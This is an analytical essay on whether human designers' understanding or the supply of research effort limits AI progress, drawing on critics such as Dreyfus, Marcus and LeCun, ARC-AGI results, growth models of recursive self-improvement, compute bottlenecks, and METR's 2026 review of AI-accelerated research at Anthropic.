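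Designing AI is an especially important task because a machine that surpassed people at it could take over the decisions that designers still make. It would have to choose what to train, devise tests that measure the right thing, and decide which kinds of program to search. A machine can surpass its designers at the task it was built for without being able to do any of this. AlphaGo Zero plays Go far better than the engineers at DeepMind, but it can't help them design its successor.

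## Whether researchers must understand intelligence, or change course, before progress can continue

AlphaGo Zero's designers could not play Go as well as their program, but they knew exactly what winning meant and had a method that kept working. Critics of AI research doubt that the field has either an equally clear goal or a method that will keep working for intelligence in general. Some argue that nobody can build intelligence without first understanding it. Others argue that researchers rely almost entirely on one method, training very large language models, and that this method will stall. Most of these critics accept that machines may surpass people one day, but deny that more computing power, more data and refining current methods will be enough.

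### Climbing a tree to reach the Moon

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus gave an early and still powerful reason to distrust a record of success. In *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (1965), a paper for the RAND Corporation, he found that work on game playing, problem solving, translation and pattern recognition had followed the same pattern, with quick, impressive results on simple cases and then unexpected difficulty. Researchers had taken the early results as steps towards general intelligence, which Dreyfus compared to the first man to climb a tree claiming progress towards reaching the Moon.

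The programs of the time applied explicit rules to lists of facts, but Dreyfus thought that people work differently. A strong chess player sees at once which part of the board matters and only then works through the moves. If a programmer tries to write rules for what matters, the program needs further rules for when to apply them, and so on without end.

Many people remember Dreyfus mainly for losing to the chess program Mac Hack in 1967, after he had written that such programs could not play even at amateur level. But rule-based AI did run into the trouble he described. Neural networks, however, learn what matters from examples, so showing that they will get stuck in the same way requires a new argument.

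The tree comparison still applies to any rising score, including the ECI, because a climber can't tell from the height reached so far how tall the tree is. It is less persuasive when the scale includes the destination. Climbing a tall tree covers less than a millionth of the distance to the Moon. On the Remote Labor Index, where 100 percent would mean matching the professional on every project, the best system has reached about 16 percent. AI systems have therefore covered a measurable part of the distance, though progress could still stop at 30 percent.

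### The argument that no mathematics can describe a mind

Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith go further than Dreyfus in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2022), arguing that the required understanding is impossible. Rapaport summarizes their reasoning in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?* (2023). In their view, the human brain is a complex system, and the only way to engineer human-level intelligence is to emulate the brain in software. That requires a mathematical model that predicts what the brain will do, and they hold that no mathematics can predict complex systems that well. Landgrebe and Smith conclude that artificial general intelligence (AGI), a single system as capable across the board as a person, is as impossible as a perpetual motion machine.

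Landgrebe and Smith conclude that no collection of examples could adequately train a machine to converse, because conversation has two properties of complex systems. What happens next depends on a long history instead of only the last step or two, and averaging over many cases loses information. For example, what "yes" means may depend on a promise somebody made an hour earlier, and a machine can't learn what that promise was from a million other people's conversations.

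Rapaport objects that Landgrebe and Smith have shown only that no known mathematics works, while their conclusion needs a proof that none ever could. Turing gave a proof of this kind when he showed that no program can determine, for every possible program, whether it will eventually stop. Landgrebe and Smith offer nothing comparable, and they cite the opinions of the physicists Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg to rule out a future revolution in mathematics. Rapaport adds that their own source on complex systems rejects the claim that such systems are incomprehensible.

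He also questions whether AI needs a perfect model of anything. A self-driving car has to cause fewer serious accidents than human drivers, and nobody asks human drivers for a mathematical proof of safety. People act on partial models of the world too. Landgrebe and Smith anticipate this objection and argue that an approximate model of a complex system fails because its errors grow exponentially. That is a good argument against long forecasts, but a system that regularly takes new observations doesn't need them. Suppose an error starts at 1 percent and doubles every two days. After two weeks it exceeds 100 percent and the forecast is worthless. If the system takes a new observation every day and brings the error back to 1 percent, the error never exceeds about 1.4 percent.

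The premise about emulating the brain has held up worst, since developers of language models never tried to emulate one. Landgrebe and Smith call mastery of language both necessary and sufficient for AGI, and they thought no one could even begin to collect the data for a network that responds appropriately throughout a conversation. ChatGPT appeared a few months after their book. They can still say that such systems don't understand what they write, but they had argued that the responses themselves would fail.

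The history of engineering gives little support to the more general claim that people can't build what they don't understand. Rapaport notes that Landgrebe and Smith's own examples of complex systems include steam engines. Thomas Newcomen's engine was pumping water out of mines by 1712. Sadi Carnot didn't publish his theory of how much work an engine can get from heat until 1824, and by then James Watt and others had made engines several times more efficient through measurement and trial. Carnot's theory did let engineers calculate the maximum possible efficiency, which they couldn't find by trial and error. AI researchers have no equivalent theory, so they can't say where their methods will stop working. This makes optimistic and pessimistic forecasts equally unreliable.

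### When the designers' knowledge really was the limit

Designers' knowledge did limit one important kind of AI. The expert systems of the 1970s and 1980s answered questions in a narrow field by applying rules that programmers got by interviewing specialists. MYCIN, a Stanford program for diagnosing serious infections, had about 500 such rules. Under one rule, if bacteria had entered the blood through the gut and the sample came from a normally sterile part of the body, there was fairly strong evidence, rated at 0.7, that the bacteria were a type called *Bacteroides*.

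MYCIN performed well within its field. In a 1979 evaluation of ten meningitis cases, expert judges found 65 percent of its treatment recommendations acceptable, compared with 42.5 to 62.5 percent for specialists at Stanford's medical school. Combining several people's knowledge and applying it consistently was enough to match a single expert.

Expert systems were hard to extend and maintain. The computer maker DEC used one called XCON to check that customers' orders contained all the parts they needed. Soloway, Bachant and Jensen (1987) reported that it had reached about 6,200 rules and that roughly half of them changed every year. That is about 12 changes per working day, any of which could interact badly with the other rules. Edward Feigenbaum, a pioneer of these systems, called extracting knowledge from specialists a bottleneck. Specialists could not put much of what they knew into words,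 so it never came out in interviews. A doctor, for example, may recognise a very sick patient from across the room without being able to say how.

This is what we would expect from the designer-limit argument. An expert system contained only what someone could state, and progress slowed to the pace of interviews with experts. The limit came from the way people put knowledge into the machine, and it disappeared when machines began to learn from examples.

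The computer scientist Richard Sutton generalised from cases like this in an essay, *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). He argued that researchers repeatedly build their own understanding of a problem into a system, which satisfies them and helps at first, but progress then levels off. Meanwhile, computing power keeps getting cheaper, and eventually a general method that uses the extra computation, through search or learning, overtakes the carefully designed system. The lesson is bitter because the researchers' expertise turned out to hinder progress. Sutton's examples include chess, where deep search beat programs built on human strategy, as well as Go, speech recognition and computer vision.

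If Sutton is right, researchers do not have to understand intelligence first, and trying to build in what they think they understand may even slow them down. The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied within days in *A Better Lesson* (2019) that human ingenuity was still needed and had only been moved to a different part of the work. Convolutional networks, which transformed computer vision, build in the human insight that an object looks much the same wherever it appears in a picture. A filter that examines nine pixels has nine weights, and the network reuses them at every position. Without this reuse, the filter would need about nine million weights for an image of a million pixels. People also designed the networks and labelled the pictures.

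Brooks is right that somebody had to invent the general methods, so Sutton's history does not show that computing power is enough by itself. But an insight about how to learn applies to many more problems than a fact about bacteria does. The nine-weight filter works on X-rays, street signs and photographs of cats, and its inventors did not need to know about medicine or traffic.

### What LeCun, Marcus and Sutskever think is missing

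Sutton doubts that language models follow his advice. In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he argued that these models imitate people when they should be learning from the consequences of their own actions. Several other prominent researchers believe that neural networks work but that the field is using them in the wrong way.

Landymore's *Experts Concerned That AI Progress Could Be Speeding Toward a Sudden Wall* reports that Yann LeCun, who helped invent convolutional networks and was Meta's chief AI scientist until late 2025, wants systems built around a "world model" that learns largely from physical data. LeCun argues that text leaves out most of what people know about the world, based partly on how much data a child sees. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours. If the two million fibres of the optic nerves each carry ten bytes a second, the child has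 taken in about 10^15 bytes, roughly 50 times as much as the largest text collections of 2023. LeCun also argues that errors compound with every token a model writes.

Neither argument establishes that language models must stall. Successive moments of vision are nearly identical, so counting bytes exaggerates how much a child learns from sight, and people who are blind from birth reason well. Errors need not compound if a model detects and corrects them, as reasoning models often do. There is also some evidence that video-generating models learn physics without LeCun's change of design. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) describes a test of Google DeepMind's Veo 3 with more than 18,000 generated videos, in which the model could simulate buoyancy and solve mazes without training on those tasks. LeCun's case is strongest for robots, which have to act in a world that text describes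 only loosely.

The psychologist Gary Marcus has argued since the 1990s that neural networks generalise badly outside their training examples. In his simplest demonstration, a network is trained to copy binary numbers using only even ones, which all end in 0. When given an odd number, which a person would copy correctly, the network still puts a 0 at the end, because it has learned which outputs are common rather than the rule "output equals input". Marcus wants systems that combine networks with explicit symbols and rules. In *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* (2022), he argued that making models bigger would not make them reliable.

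Today's models do much better than that small network, but they can still fail in ways that no person with their other abilities would. According to Stanford HAI, models can win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad but can't reliably tell the time. Researchers call this "jagged intelligence", and it is the best current evidence for Marcus's view.

Ilya Sutskever's doubts attract attention because he did much to promote scaling as OpenAI's chief scientist. "The 2010s were the age of scaling," he told Reuters in November 2024, adding that everyone was now looking for the next thing. A year later, he told Patel that models generalise dramatically worse than people. He compared them to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and memorises every technique, and said that another student who practises for 100 hours and does nearly as well will probably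 have the better career.

*Is AI progress slowing down?*, a December 2024 essay by Narayanan, Ströbl and Kapoor, gave little weight to changes of mind like Sutskever's. Industry leaders had promised continued scaling until a month before, almost nothing new had come to light, and they had money at stake in either story. Sutskever was by then running a start-up that needed investors to believe in a new approach, but his argument about generalisation still deserves an answer on its merits. The essay also called it premature to declare scaling dead, because nobody had shown that the ideas for continuing it had been tried and had failed.

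### Incentives, hardware and fashion

Even if better methods exist, researchers may have little reason to look for them. Sara Hooker, who also doubts that making models larger is still worthwhile, made part of this argument in *The Hardware Lottery* (2020). A research idea can win because it suits the available chips and software, whatever its other merits. Neural networks need enormous numbers of simple multiplications, and they languished for decades until researchers found that graphics chips, developed for video games, were ideal for them. Chipmakers now design their products around the Transformer, so very different architectures are slow and expensive to try.

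Money also narrows the search, because a company about to spend a billion dollars on a training run has good reason to choose a method it knows will work. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026) counts only five companies that have been able to spend the billions needed for a cutting-edge general-purpose model, and considers OpenAI and Anthropic to be setting the pace and direction. Universities have largely dropped out of this work. Industry produced over 90 percent of notable frontier models in 2025, according to the AI Index findings quoted in OODA Loop's *The 2026 AI Index Report* (2026).

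In June 2024, François Chollet told Patel that OpenAI had probably set back progress towards AGI by five to ten years, because it had made other companies secretive and had drawn money and talent away from other approaches and into language models.

The people who hold these views have had little trouble getting funding, though. LeCun left Meta to found a company that works on world models, and Sutskever's start-up raised billions of dollars before it had a product. The institutional argument is also a reason to doubt that progress has a ceiling, because if fashion has kept researchers from trying most of the alternatives, many will still be available when the current method stops producing gains. The risk of a narrow field is a long pause while people retrain, rewrite their software and perhaps redesign the chips.

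### How many experts agree

The best-known survey comes from the *AAAI 2025 Presidential Panel on the Future of AI Research*, a report by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a leading scientific society in the field. The survey had 475 respondents, about two thirds of them academics. When asked how likely it was that "scaling up current AI approaches" would yield AGI, 76 percent answered "unlikely" or "very unlikely".

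That is a large majority, but someone can doubt that scaling alone will produce AGI and still expect AI to improve for decades. Respondents also had to decide for themselves what counted as a current approach. The first reasoning models were about six months old when the panel published its report in March 2025. A respondent who took scaling to mean bigger pretraining runs could have answered "very unlikely" and then felt vindicated by later models that many others would call scaled-up versions of the same approach. The respondents also chose to take part, so they may not represent the field.

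Every five years, a panel of experts writes an assessment for Stanford University's One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100). Smith (2026) reprints the November 2026 takeaways in *AI100 longitudinal study examines how AI has entered the mainstream*. According to these takeaways, scaling produced the main advances in generative AI since 2021 but "is running into data and compute constraints", which is moving the frontier towards reasoning and inference compute. Constantin (2026) adds in *Stanford AI100 report* that the 12-person panel, which includes Hooker, expects the next phase to also rely on smarter algorithms and smaller models.

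So the panel sees a change of course already under way. It is mostly concerned about the price and supply of inputs, which suggests a slowdown rather than a limit. In its last takeaway, the panel warns that we should expect another five years of surprises if the current pace continues.

Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer of neural networks, takes a similar position. Landymore reports that he told *The Guardian* there is a clear possibility of hitting a wall, but that he thought continued progress was more likely. Nobody has asked a representative group of researchers to estimate the probability of hitting a wall, so people often cite the 76 percent figure instead, though it doesn't measure that probability.

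### ARC-AGI, a test built to resist scaling

A fairer way to judge these arguments is to look at what critics predicted machines would find hard. Chollet supplied an unusually good test in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). He argued that skill at a task is weak evidence of intelligence if a system has had unlimited practice at it, and defined intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills. His test, now called ARC-AGI-1, uses puzzles made of coloured grids. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of grids, and the same unstated rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second. The rule might be to fill every closed shape with yellow. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid, getting every square right. Chollet kept some puzzles secret so that models could not memorise them.

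For years the test worked as he intended. GPT-3 scored 0 percent in 2020, and GPT-4o, a far more capable model, scored only about 5 percent in 2024. In December 2024, a preview of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 87.5 percent. The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded to run the test, has since released two harder versions. ARC-AGI-2 includes only puzzles that at least two people solved within two attempts. ARC-AGI-3 replaces the puzzles with small video games that come without instructions, so the player has to discover the goal as well as the rules.

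| Version | Released | Early score | Later score | Time from release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | November 2019 | 0% (GPT-3) | 87.5% (o3 preview, December 2024) | 5 years |
| ARC-AGI-2 | March 2025 | under 5% (several models) | 84.6% (Gemini 3 Deep Think, February 2026) | 11 months |
| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | 0.5% (Claude Opus 4.6) | 62.7% (GPT-6 Astra, September 2026) | 5 months |

Scores from different versions are not comparable. On ARC-AGI-3, the Foundation divides the number of actions a person needed by the number the system took, and squares the result. A system that takes ten times as many actions to finish a level scores 1 percent on it, so the near-zero scores in March partly reflected inefficient play. Still, each version lasted much less time than the one before, even though its designers had studied how models beat its predecessor.

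In 2024 critics objected that o3 had got its result by brute force, but the objection about cost failed within about a year. ARC Prize estimated that o3 cost $4,500 per puzzle, compared with about $5 for a person. A year later GPT-5.2 Pro scored 90.5 percent for $11.64 per puzzle, and in early 2026 Gemini 3.1 Pro reached 98 percent for 52 cents. The cost per puzzle had fallen more than 8,000-fold in about 14 months. Prices for other work will not have fallen as fast, because companies had good reason to prepare for such a famous test and OpenAI had trained the o3 preview on some of the published practice puzzles.

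The latest dispute is over harnesses, the software that passes observations to a model and carries out its actions. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent with ARC Prize's Standard harness, which is the same for every company. On the same day, it scored 99.9 percent with another ARC Prize harness that uses OpenAI's features for managing what the model keeps in its context during a long game. OpenAI announced that Astra "saturates" the test. The Next Web replied in a headline that the number came from a harness, not the model.

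The score from the standard harness is the fair one for comparing Astra with Claude Opus 5, which scored 30.2 percent in July. But the critics claim that systems built with current methods cannot handle unfamiliar problems, and a harness is part of such a system. The higher score is therefore fair evidence against their claim, as long as the harness used to achieve it contains no hints about the games. The 37-point gap also supports Brooks, since OpenAI's engineers designed the features that closed it.

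ARC Prize does not claim that Astra is AGI, and the test was never meant to prove that. It was meant to reveal a missing ability through low scores, so a high score shows only that this test no longer reveals one.

### Forecasts that failed on both sides

Optimists have made some of the worst predictions in the history of AI. In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, who had written one of the first AI programs, expected a computer to be world chess champion within ten years. In 1965 Simon wrote that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning, said in 2016 that hospitals should stop training radiologists, because AI would outperform them within five years or perhaps ten.

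The sceptics' predictions have been no better. LeCun said on Lex Fridman's podcast in January 2022 that no model trained on text, however powerful, would learn that an object on a table moves when somebody pushes the table, because he thought this was too obvious for anyone to have written down. According to SVVN's *Báo cáo của Đại học Stanford*, a Vietnamese news report, the 2021 AI100 panel expected common-sense reasoning to remain difficult for AI.

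| Date | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 1958 | Simon and Newell: a computer chess champion within 10 years | Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov after 39 years |
| 1965 | Simon: machines able to do any human work within 20 years | Still not true after 61 years |
| 2016 | Hinton: AI better than radiologists within 5 to 10 years | Hospitals still train and hire radiologists |
| 2021 | AI100 panel: common sense to remain difficult | Language models soon handled much of it |
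| January 2022 | LeCun: text can't teach a model about objects on moving tables | ChatGPT could answer such questions within about a year |
| March 2022 | Marcus: deep learning is hitting a wall | GPT-4 arrived a year later |
| June 2024 | Chollet: OpenAI has set back AGI by 5 to 10 years | An OpenAI model scored 87.5% on his test in six months |

These are famous failures and not a random sample, so they can't show which side is wrong more often, but the two sides were wrong in different ways. The optimists predicted that AI would do something broad, such as all human work or the work of a whole profession, and were wrong about how long it would take. The sceptics usually said that a particular kind of system could not do a particular thing, and such a system did it soon afterwards. Marcus's forecast is harder to score than LeCun's, because he was writing about reliability, and models are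 still unreliable. Chollet's can't be scored strictly either, since nobody knows how fast a less secretive field would have moved.

Recent forecasts show the same contrast. Naam finds that the scenario *AI 2027*, published in 2025, greatly overestimated the length of real research tasks that AI could handle, though he also calls many of its predictions stunningly accurate. Stanford HAI's *AI100* (2026) describes a talk by the panel's chair, Michael Wooldridge, on why insiders in the field underestimated how far scaling the Transformer would go. There is therefore little reason to expect later models to fail at a task just because today's do, or to expect AI to do a whole job soon just because it can do one part of it.

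### Whether reasoning models vindicate the sceptics

Reasoning models, which arrived in late 2024, are the most important case, and both sides cite them as support. Sceptics can point out that four years of larger models had barely raised the ARC-AGI-1 score, and that it jumped only when OpenAI changed the method. Chollet had said for years that a system would need to search for a solution to each new problem instead of recalling one, and he interpreted o3 as doing roughly that. Marcus has argued that he was right too, because the newer systems write and run computer code, which is a way to combine networks with symbols.

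The ECI is partly consistent with the sceptics' view. The best score rose slowly after GPT-4's release, then jumped with the reasoning model o1. It looks as if one method was producing smaller gains until another replaced it, but GPT-4's score is uncertain enough that the earlier rise could have been faster.

But the sceptics had predicted that progress would need a change of direction, not just something new. LeCun wanted a different kind of model, Marcus wanted explicit rules, and Chollet thought that the focus on language models had delayed the solution by years. OpenAI's solution still used a language model. It added reinforcement learning, a decades-old technique, and more computation for each answer to a large pretrained Transformer, without a new theory of intelligence. This approach also fits Sutton's 2019 recommendation of two general methods, search and learning.

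The sceptics were largely right that bigger pretraining runs would not be enough, but wrong about how big a change was needed. The stronger claim, that current methods will stall, can be tested only if critics say in advance which methods count as current. If "current methods" in 2022 meant pretraining on text, they did need a supplement within about two years. If the term also covers every later supplement that works, the claim can never be tested. Believers in scaling make the same mistake if they count every new idea as more scaling.

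The next change of method may not come as quickly as reasoning models did. Researchers had a good way to train networks with several layers by 1986, but a deep network didn't decisively win the leading image-recognition contest until 2012. For most of those 26 years, researchers didn't have enough data or fast enough chips.

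## Whether the supply of research effort limits progress

People have to find each new training method, and few can do that work. If each advance also takes more work than the last, progress slows unless research effort keeps growing. Economists have measured this effect in other industries, which gives this argument a firmer basis than the other arguments that designers' limits hold back AI.

### Eighteen times the research for the same progress

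Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, measured how much research it takes to keep an industry improving at a steady pace. Their best-known example is the computer chip. The number of transistors on a chip has doubled about every two years since the early 1970s, a regularity known as Moore's law, but by 2014 each doubling took about 18 times as much research effort as in 1971. They measured this effort in people rather than dollars by dividing research spending by the wages of skilled workers.

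They found that research productivity, the growth that a given amount of research produces, has declined similarly for crop yields and medicine. They estimated that it halves about every 13 years in the US economy as a whole.

This is good evidence that ideas get harder to find, but the chip industry kept up its pace over those four decades by adding researchers. Transistor counts doubled about 21 times between 1971 and 2014, while research effort doubled only about four times, so each doubling of effort supported about five doublings of the transistor count. If chips had been able to design chips, so that each doubling of the count also doubled the research effort, Moore's law would have sped up dramatically.

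### When AI does the research

Unlike chips, AI systems can increasingly do research. In recursive self-improvement, each generation of AI systems improves the next. In a July 2026 contribution to METR's *Notes*, Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham discuss a model of whether this feedback could be strong enough to make acceleration self-sustaining.

A simple relative of the model that Bloom and colleagues used shows what the answer depends on. Let A be the efficiency of AI software and E the research effort that goes into improving it. Leaving out a constant,

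growth rate of A = E^λ × A^(−β)

The exponent λ determines how much faster software improves when research effort increases. If λ is 1, twice as much effort improves software twice as fast. If researchers often duplicate one another's work, λ is lower. At 0.5, a hundred times as many researchers improve software only ten times as fast. Duplication could be a particular problem when AIs do the research, since thousands of copies of one model may well produce the same ideas. The exponent β determines how quickly ideas get harder to find as software improves.

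When people do the research and their effort, E, grows at a steady rate, the growth rate of A settles at r times that rate, where r = λ/β. For chips, r was about 5.

Now suppose that AI does all the research. If software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so E rises in proportion to A. The growth rate of A becomes A^(λ−β), and each doubling of A multiplies the time needed for the next doubling by

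2^(β−λ)

With λ = 1, each doubling takes 0.89 times as long as the last if r is 1.2, and 1.35 times as long if r is 0.7. The table starts with an assumed first doubling time of three months. Ten doublings make software about a thousand times as efficient.

| r | Each doubling time compared with the last | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 0.89 | 19 months |
| 1 | 1 | 30 months |
| 0.7 | 1.35 | 13 years |

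In the first row, the formula fits infinitely many doublings into about 27 months. That is impossible, so something the model leaves out, such as the time a training run takes or a physical limit on efficiency, must slow or stop the doublings before then. In the last row, each doubling takes longer than the one before, but the doublings never stop, so even in this case a shortage of ideas does not set a ceiling.

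An r below 1 also allows more acceleration than the last row suggests, because AI need not provide all the growth in research effort. Suppose developers keep adding chips at a steady rate, and those chips run AI researchers whose number also rises with A. In the long run, software then improves 1/(1 − r) times as fast as it would if A added nothing to research effort, or 3.3 times as fast for an r of 0.7.

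### Estimates of r

The best records come from Stockfish, a chess program whose developers test each proposed change by having versions of the program play thousands of games. *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) uses these records to estimate an r of about 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15, which is too large to rule out an r of 1. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025) reviews the evidence for AI software and settles on a range of 0.4 to 3.6, with a median of 1.2.

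The range is wide because both quantities used to calculate r are poorly known. Suppose research effort on language models has doubled every year. If algorithms improved threefold a year, r is ln(3)/ln(2), or about 1.6. With the 1.57-fold rate that Patel and Han measured in small models, r is 0.65. With Ho's guess of tenfold a year, it is 3.3. Nobody has good figures for effort either, since companies do not publish how many people work on algorithms or how much computing power they use for experiments.

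Scale-dependent methods, which become more valuable as training runs grow, could make all these figures too high. If half of the measured gain came from running existing methods on more compute, research produced only the other half, and an r of 1.6 falls to 0.8. If the share was 88 percent, as in the results of Gundlach and colleagues, r falls to about 0.2. But this correction can be too large, because researchers had to invent the Transformer before anyone could scale it. Researchers with a fixed set of chips would also concentrate on methods that work at that scale.

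So the published estimates cannot establish whether r is above 1. They are also based on past research by people, and r should eventually fall as software approaches the best possible efficiency.

### Ideas need computing power to test them

The model so far treats research effort as one quantity, but AI research needs both thinking and experiments. A company with a million AIs working as researchers could produce many proposals for a better training method, but it would still have to train models to find out which ones work. The AIs would also need chips to run on, which leaves fewer for experiments.

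Economists describe such combinations with a production function. Let L be the research labour, from people and AI together, and C the compute for experiments, both measured relative to today's level. With equal weights,

E = (½L^ρ + ½C^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one input can replace the other. At σ = 1, the formula becomes √(LC). The next table shows what happens if AI multiplies research labour by a hundred while the compute for experiments stays the same.

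| Elasticity of substitution | Research input from 100 times the labour | Research input from unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|
| Close to 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.98 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 5.3 | 16 |
| 1 | 10 | no limit |
| 2.58 | 35 | no limit |

At an elasticity of 0.5, a hundred times as much labour roughly doubles research input, and no amount of further labour would raise it beyond that. Research would then speed up only if compute did too, whatever the value of r. At an elasticity of 1, the same increase in labour gives ten times the research input.

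In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure the elasticity of substitution between compute and labour, using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' salaries over that period. If companies can easily substitute compute for labour, they should have bought much more compute per researcher. If they can't, the ratio of compute to researchers should hardly have changed.

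Their first analysis gave an elasticity of 2.58, which would mean that compute is hardly a bottleneck. In the second, they used the same data but assumed that useful experiments have to be nearly as large as the best models of the day. They therefore measured compute by the number of such experiments a company could afford, and the elasticity was −0.10, in effect zero. Companies bought far more compute per researcher, but the largest training runs grew as well, so the number of full-size experiments per researcher responded little to the fall in price.

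The answer therefore depends on whether small experiments are informative enough. Davidson (2025) argued against the pessimistic reading in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* He pointed out that the number of near-frontier experiments companies can run has not risen much over the past decade, because their largest models have grown so fast. If such experiments were the bottleneck, algorithmic progress should have slowed as ideas became harder to find, but Ho and colleagues found no clear slowing up to 2023.

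This reply is weaker if small tests miss methods whose benefits depend on scale. But if compute stops growing while software keeps improving, the largest possible run also stays the same size. Researchers could still run as many full-size tests each year as before, though no more, and each test could produce a more capable model. On this evidence, an elasticity near zero looks too pessimistic, but there is little reason to be confident that it is as high as 1.

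### How much AI helps researchers so far

Developers already use AI heavily in their own research, so some effect should be observable. The cleanest way to measure it is to randomly assign whether a programmer may use AI on each task. When METR tried this with experienced open-source developers in early 2025, AI made their tasks take 19 percent longer. METR (2026) repeated the experiment with newer tools. With AI, tasks took 18 percent less time for developers from the original group and 4 percent less for new recruits, but both confidence intervals included zero.

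The second experiment probably understates the benefit. Some developers no longer wanted to work without AI, so the people and tasks that gain the most from it were likely missing from the data. METR concluded that the tools of late 2025 probably sped up these developers, though it could not tell from the experiment by how much.

Estimates for AI companies are higher but less rigorous. *My picture of the present in AI*, an outside assessment from early 2026, put the speed-up in research engineering at OpenAI and Anthropic at about 1.4-fold at the start of the year and 1.6-fold a few months later. Anthropic's staff gave much larger figures. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* asked Anthropic to explain what the question behind its survey was and how long people had spent answering it. By October, staff who used Anthropic's best internal model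 put their own productivity at around 12 times what it would have been without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

These surveys deserve little weight. METR (2026) warns that people struggle to answer complicated quantitative questions about their own work. A programmer who finishes one script in an hour instead of twelve may report a twelvefold gain, even though they spent most of the week in meetings, waiting for training runs and deciding what to try next.

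Counting code avoids relying on memory, but code is only one input to research. Anthropic reported that in the second quarter of 2026 its contributors merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, argues that this implies at least a doubling of each researcher's output, though this is a personal opinion that some colleagues reject. If coding has a weight of one third in research and everything else stays the same, one standard formula for combining inputs turns an eightfold rise in code into a doubling of output, since 8^(1/3) = 2.

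Kwa's argument depends on code being as valuable per line as before and no more verbose. That is doubtful, because AI tools make it easy to write code that nobody would previously have bothered to write. Demirer and colleagues found that software releases rose far less than coding activity.

Anthropic and OpenAI have also tried to measure how much of their research AI can do. Anthropic estimates that Claude led 26 percent of its AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1 percent in February. "Led" here still means working under human supervision, and Anthropic used its own models to rate the work. On 6 September OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system able to do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still choose the research priorities, and they had to step in on more than half of the four-to-eight-hour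 tasks that OpenAI's agents completed successfully.

A system can lead a quarter of the tasks without producing a quarter of the progress, because the tasks it takes over first are probably the easiest. The rise in its share from under 1 percent to a quarter in six months is harder to dismiss, provided the raters did not become more lenient.

### METR's investigation of Anthropic

METR (2026) reviewed the risk report Anthropic published in February and found its case on automated research inadequate. Anthropic had relied on a small staff survey, and METR thought the argument overlooked the possibility that AI could substantially speed up research well before it could do all of it. Six months later, METR had evidence that AI was speeding up research in this way.

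METR's staff examined Anthropic's research from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and published their findings on 5 November. Zvi quotes METR's list of what they saw, which included test scores for unreleased models, figures for training compute and algorithmic efficiency, staff numbers, code output and spending on AI agents. METR's staff also held about 15 interviews. Anthropic withheld a few items as too sensitive.

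They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, although 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised them. The most concrete evidence was that Anthropic's score on its own version of the ECI had risen since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95 percent interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the current acceleration. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR attributed about 80 percent of the acceleration to the use of AI but stressed how uncertain this number is. At 1.9 times the old pace, the increase is 0.9 of the old pace, of which AI would contribute 0.72 and everything else 0.18. Anthropic's researchers said that AI helped mainly by assisting people, with some signs that fully autonomous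 work would soon matter more.

An acceleration of this size is surprising if compute did not cause it. *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, uncutnews.ch's German version of METR's text, gives METR's explanation that, because of diminishing returns and the dependence on compute, it would normally require a remarkable increase in some other input. By a rough calculation, if compute had been supplying 59 percent of the growth in effective compute and kept growing at the same rate, algorithms would have to improve 3.2 times as fast as before for total growth to be 1.9 times as fast. If algorithms had been improving tenfold a year rather than threefold, the factor is about 2.5. Either research at Anthropic has become far more productive, or part of the rise in the index reflects something other than a general gain in capability.

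The acceleration also lasted too long for a single increase in effort to explain it easily. In the model with λ = 1 and r = 1, suppose algorithms improve threefold a year and a new AI tool suddenly doubles research effort. The pace of progress also doubles, but the easier remaining ideas run out faster. Half of the extra speed disappears within about four and a half months, and after a year progress is only 20 percent faster than before the tool. To sustain double the old pace for a year, AI would have to keep becoming more helpful. That is plausible, because Anthropic's models improved throughout the year, but an unusually productive series of ideas would produce much the same data.

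METR, which could see Anthropic's figures, saw no evidence that limits on algorithms, data, training compute or compute for experiments would prevent further progress in the following 12 months. This is direct evidence against a tight compute bottleneck. But METR changed its view of the bottlenecks several times as it received more detail, and was not confident in its final view.

Outsiders cannot check most of this. METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, argued in a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that the details were commercially sensitive and would show other developers how to go faster. He accepted that the removal made METR's work harder to check. METR acknowledged that people have to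 trust its judgment more than they should.

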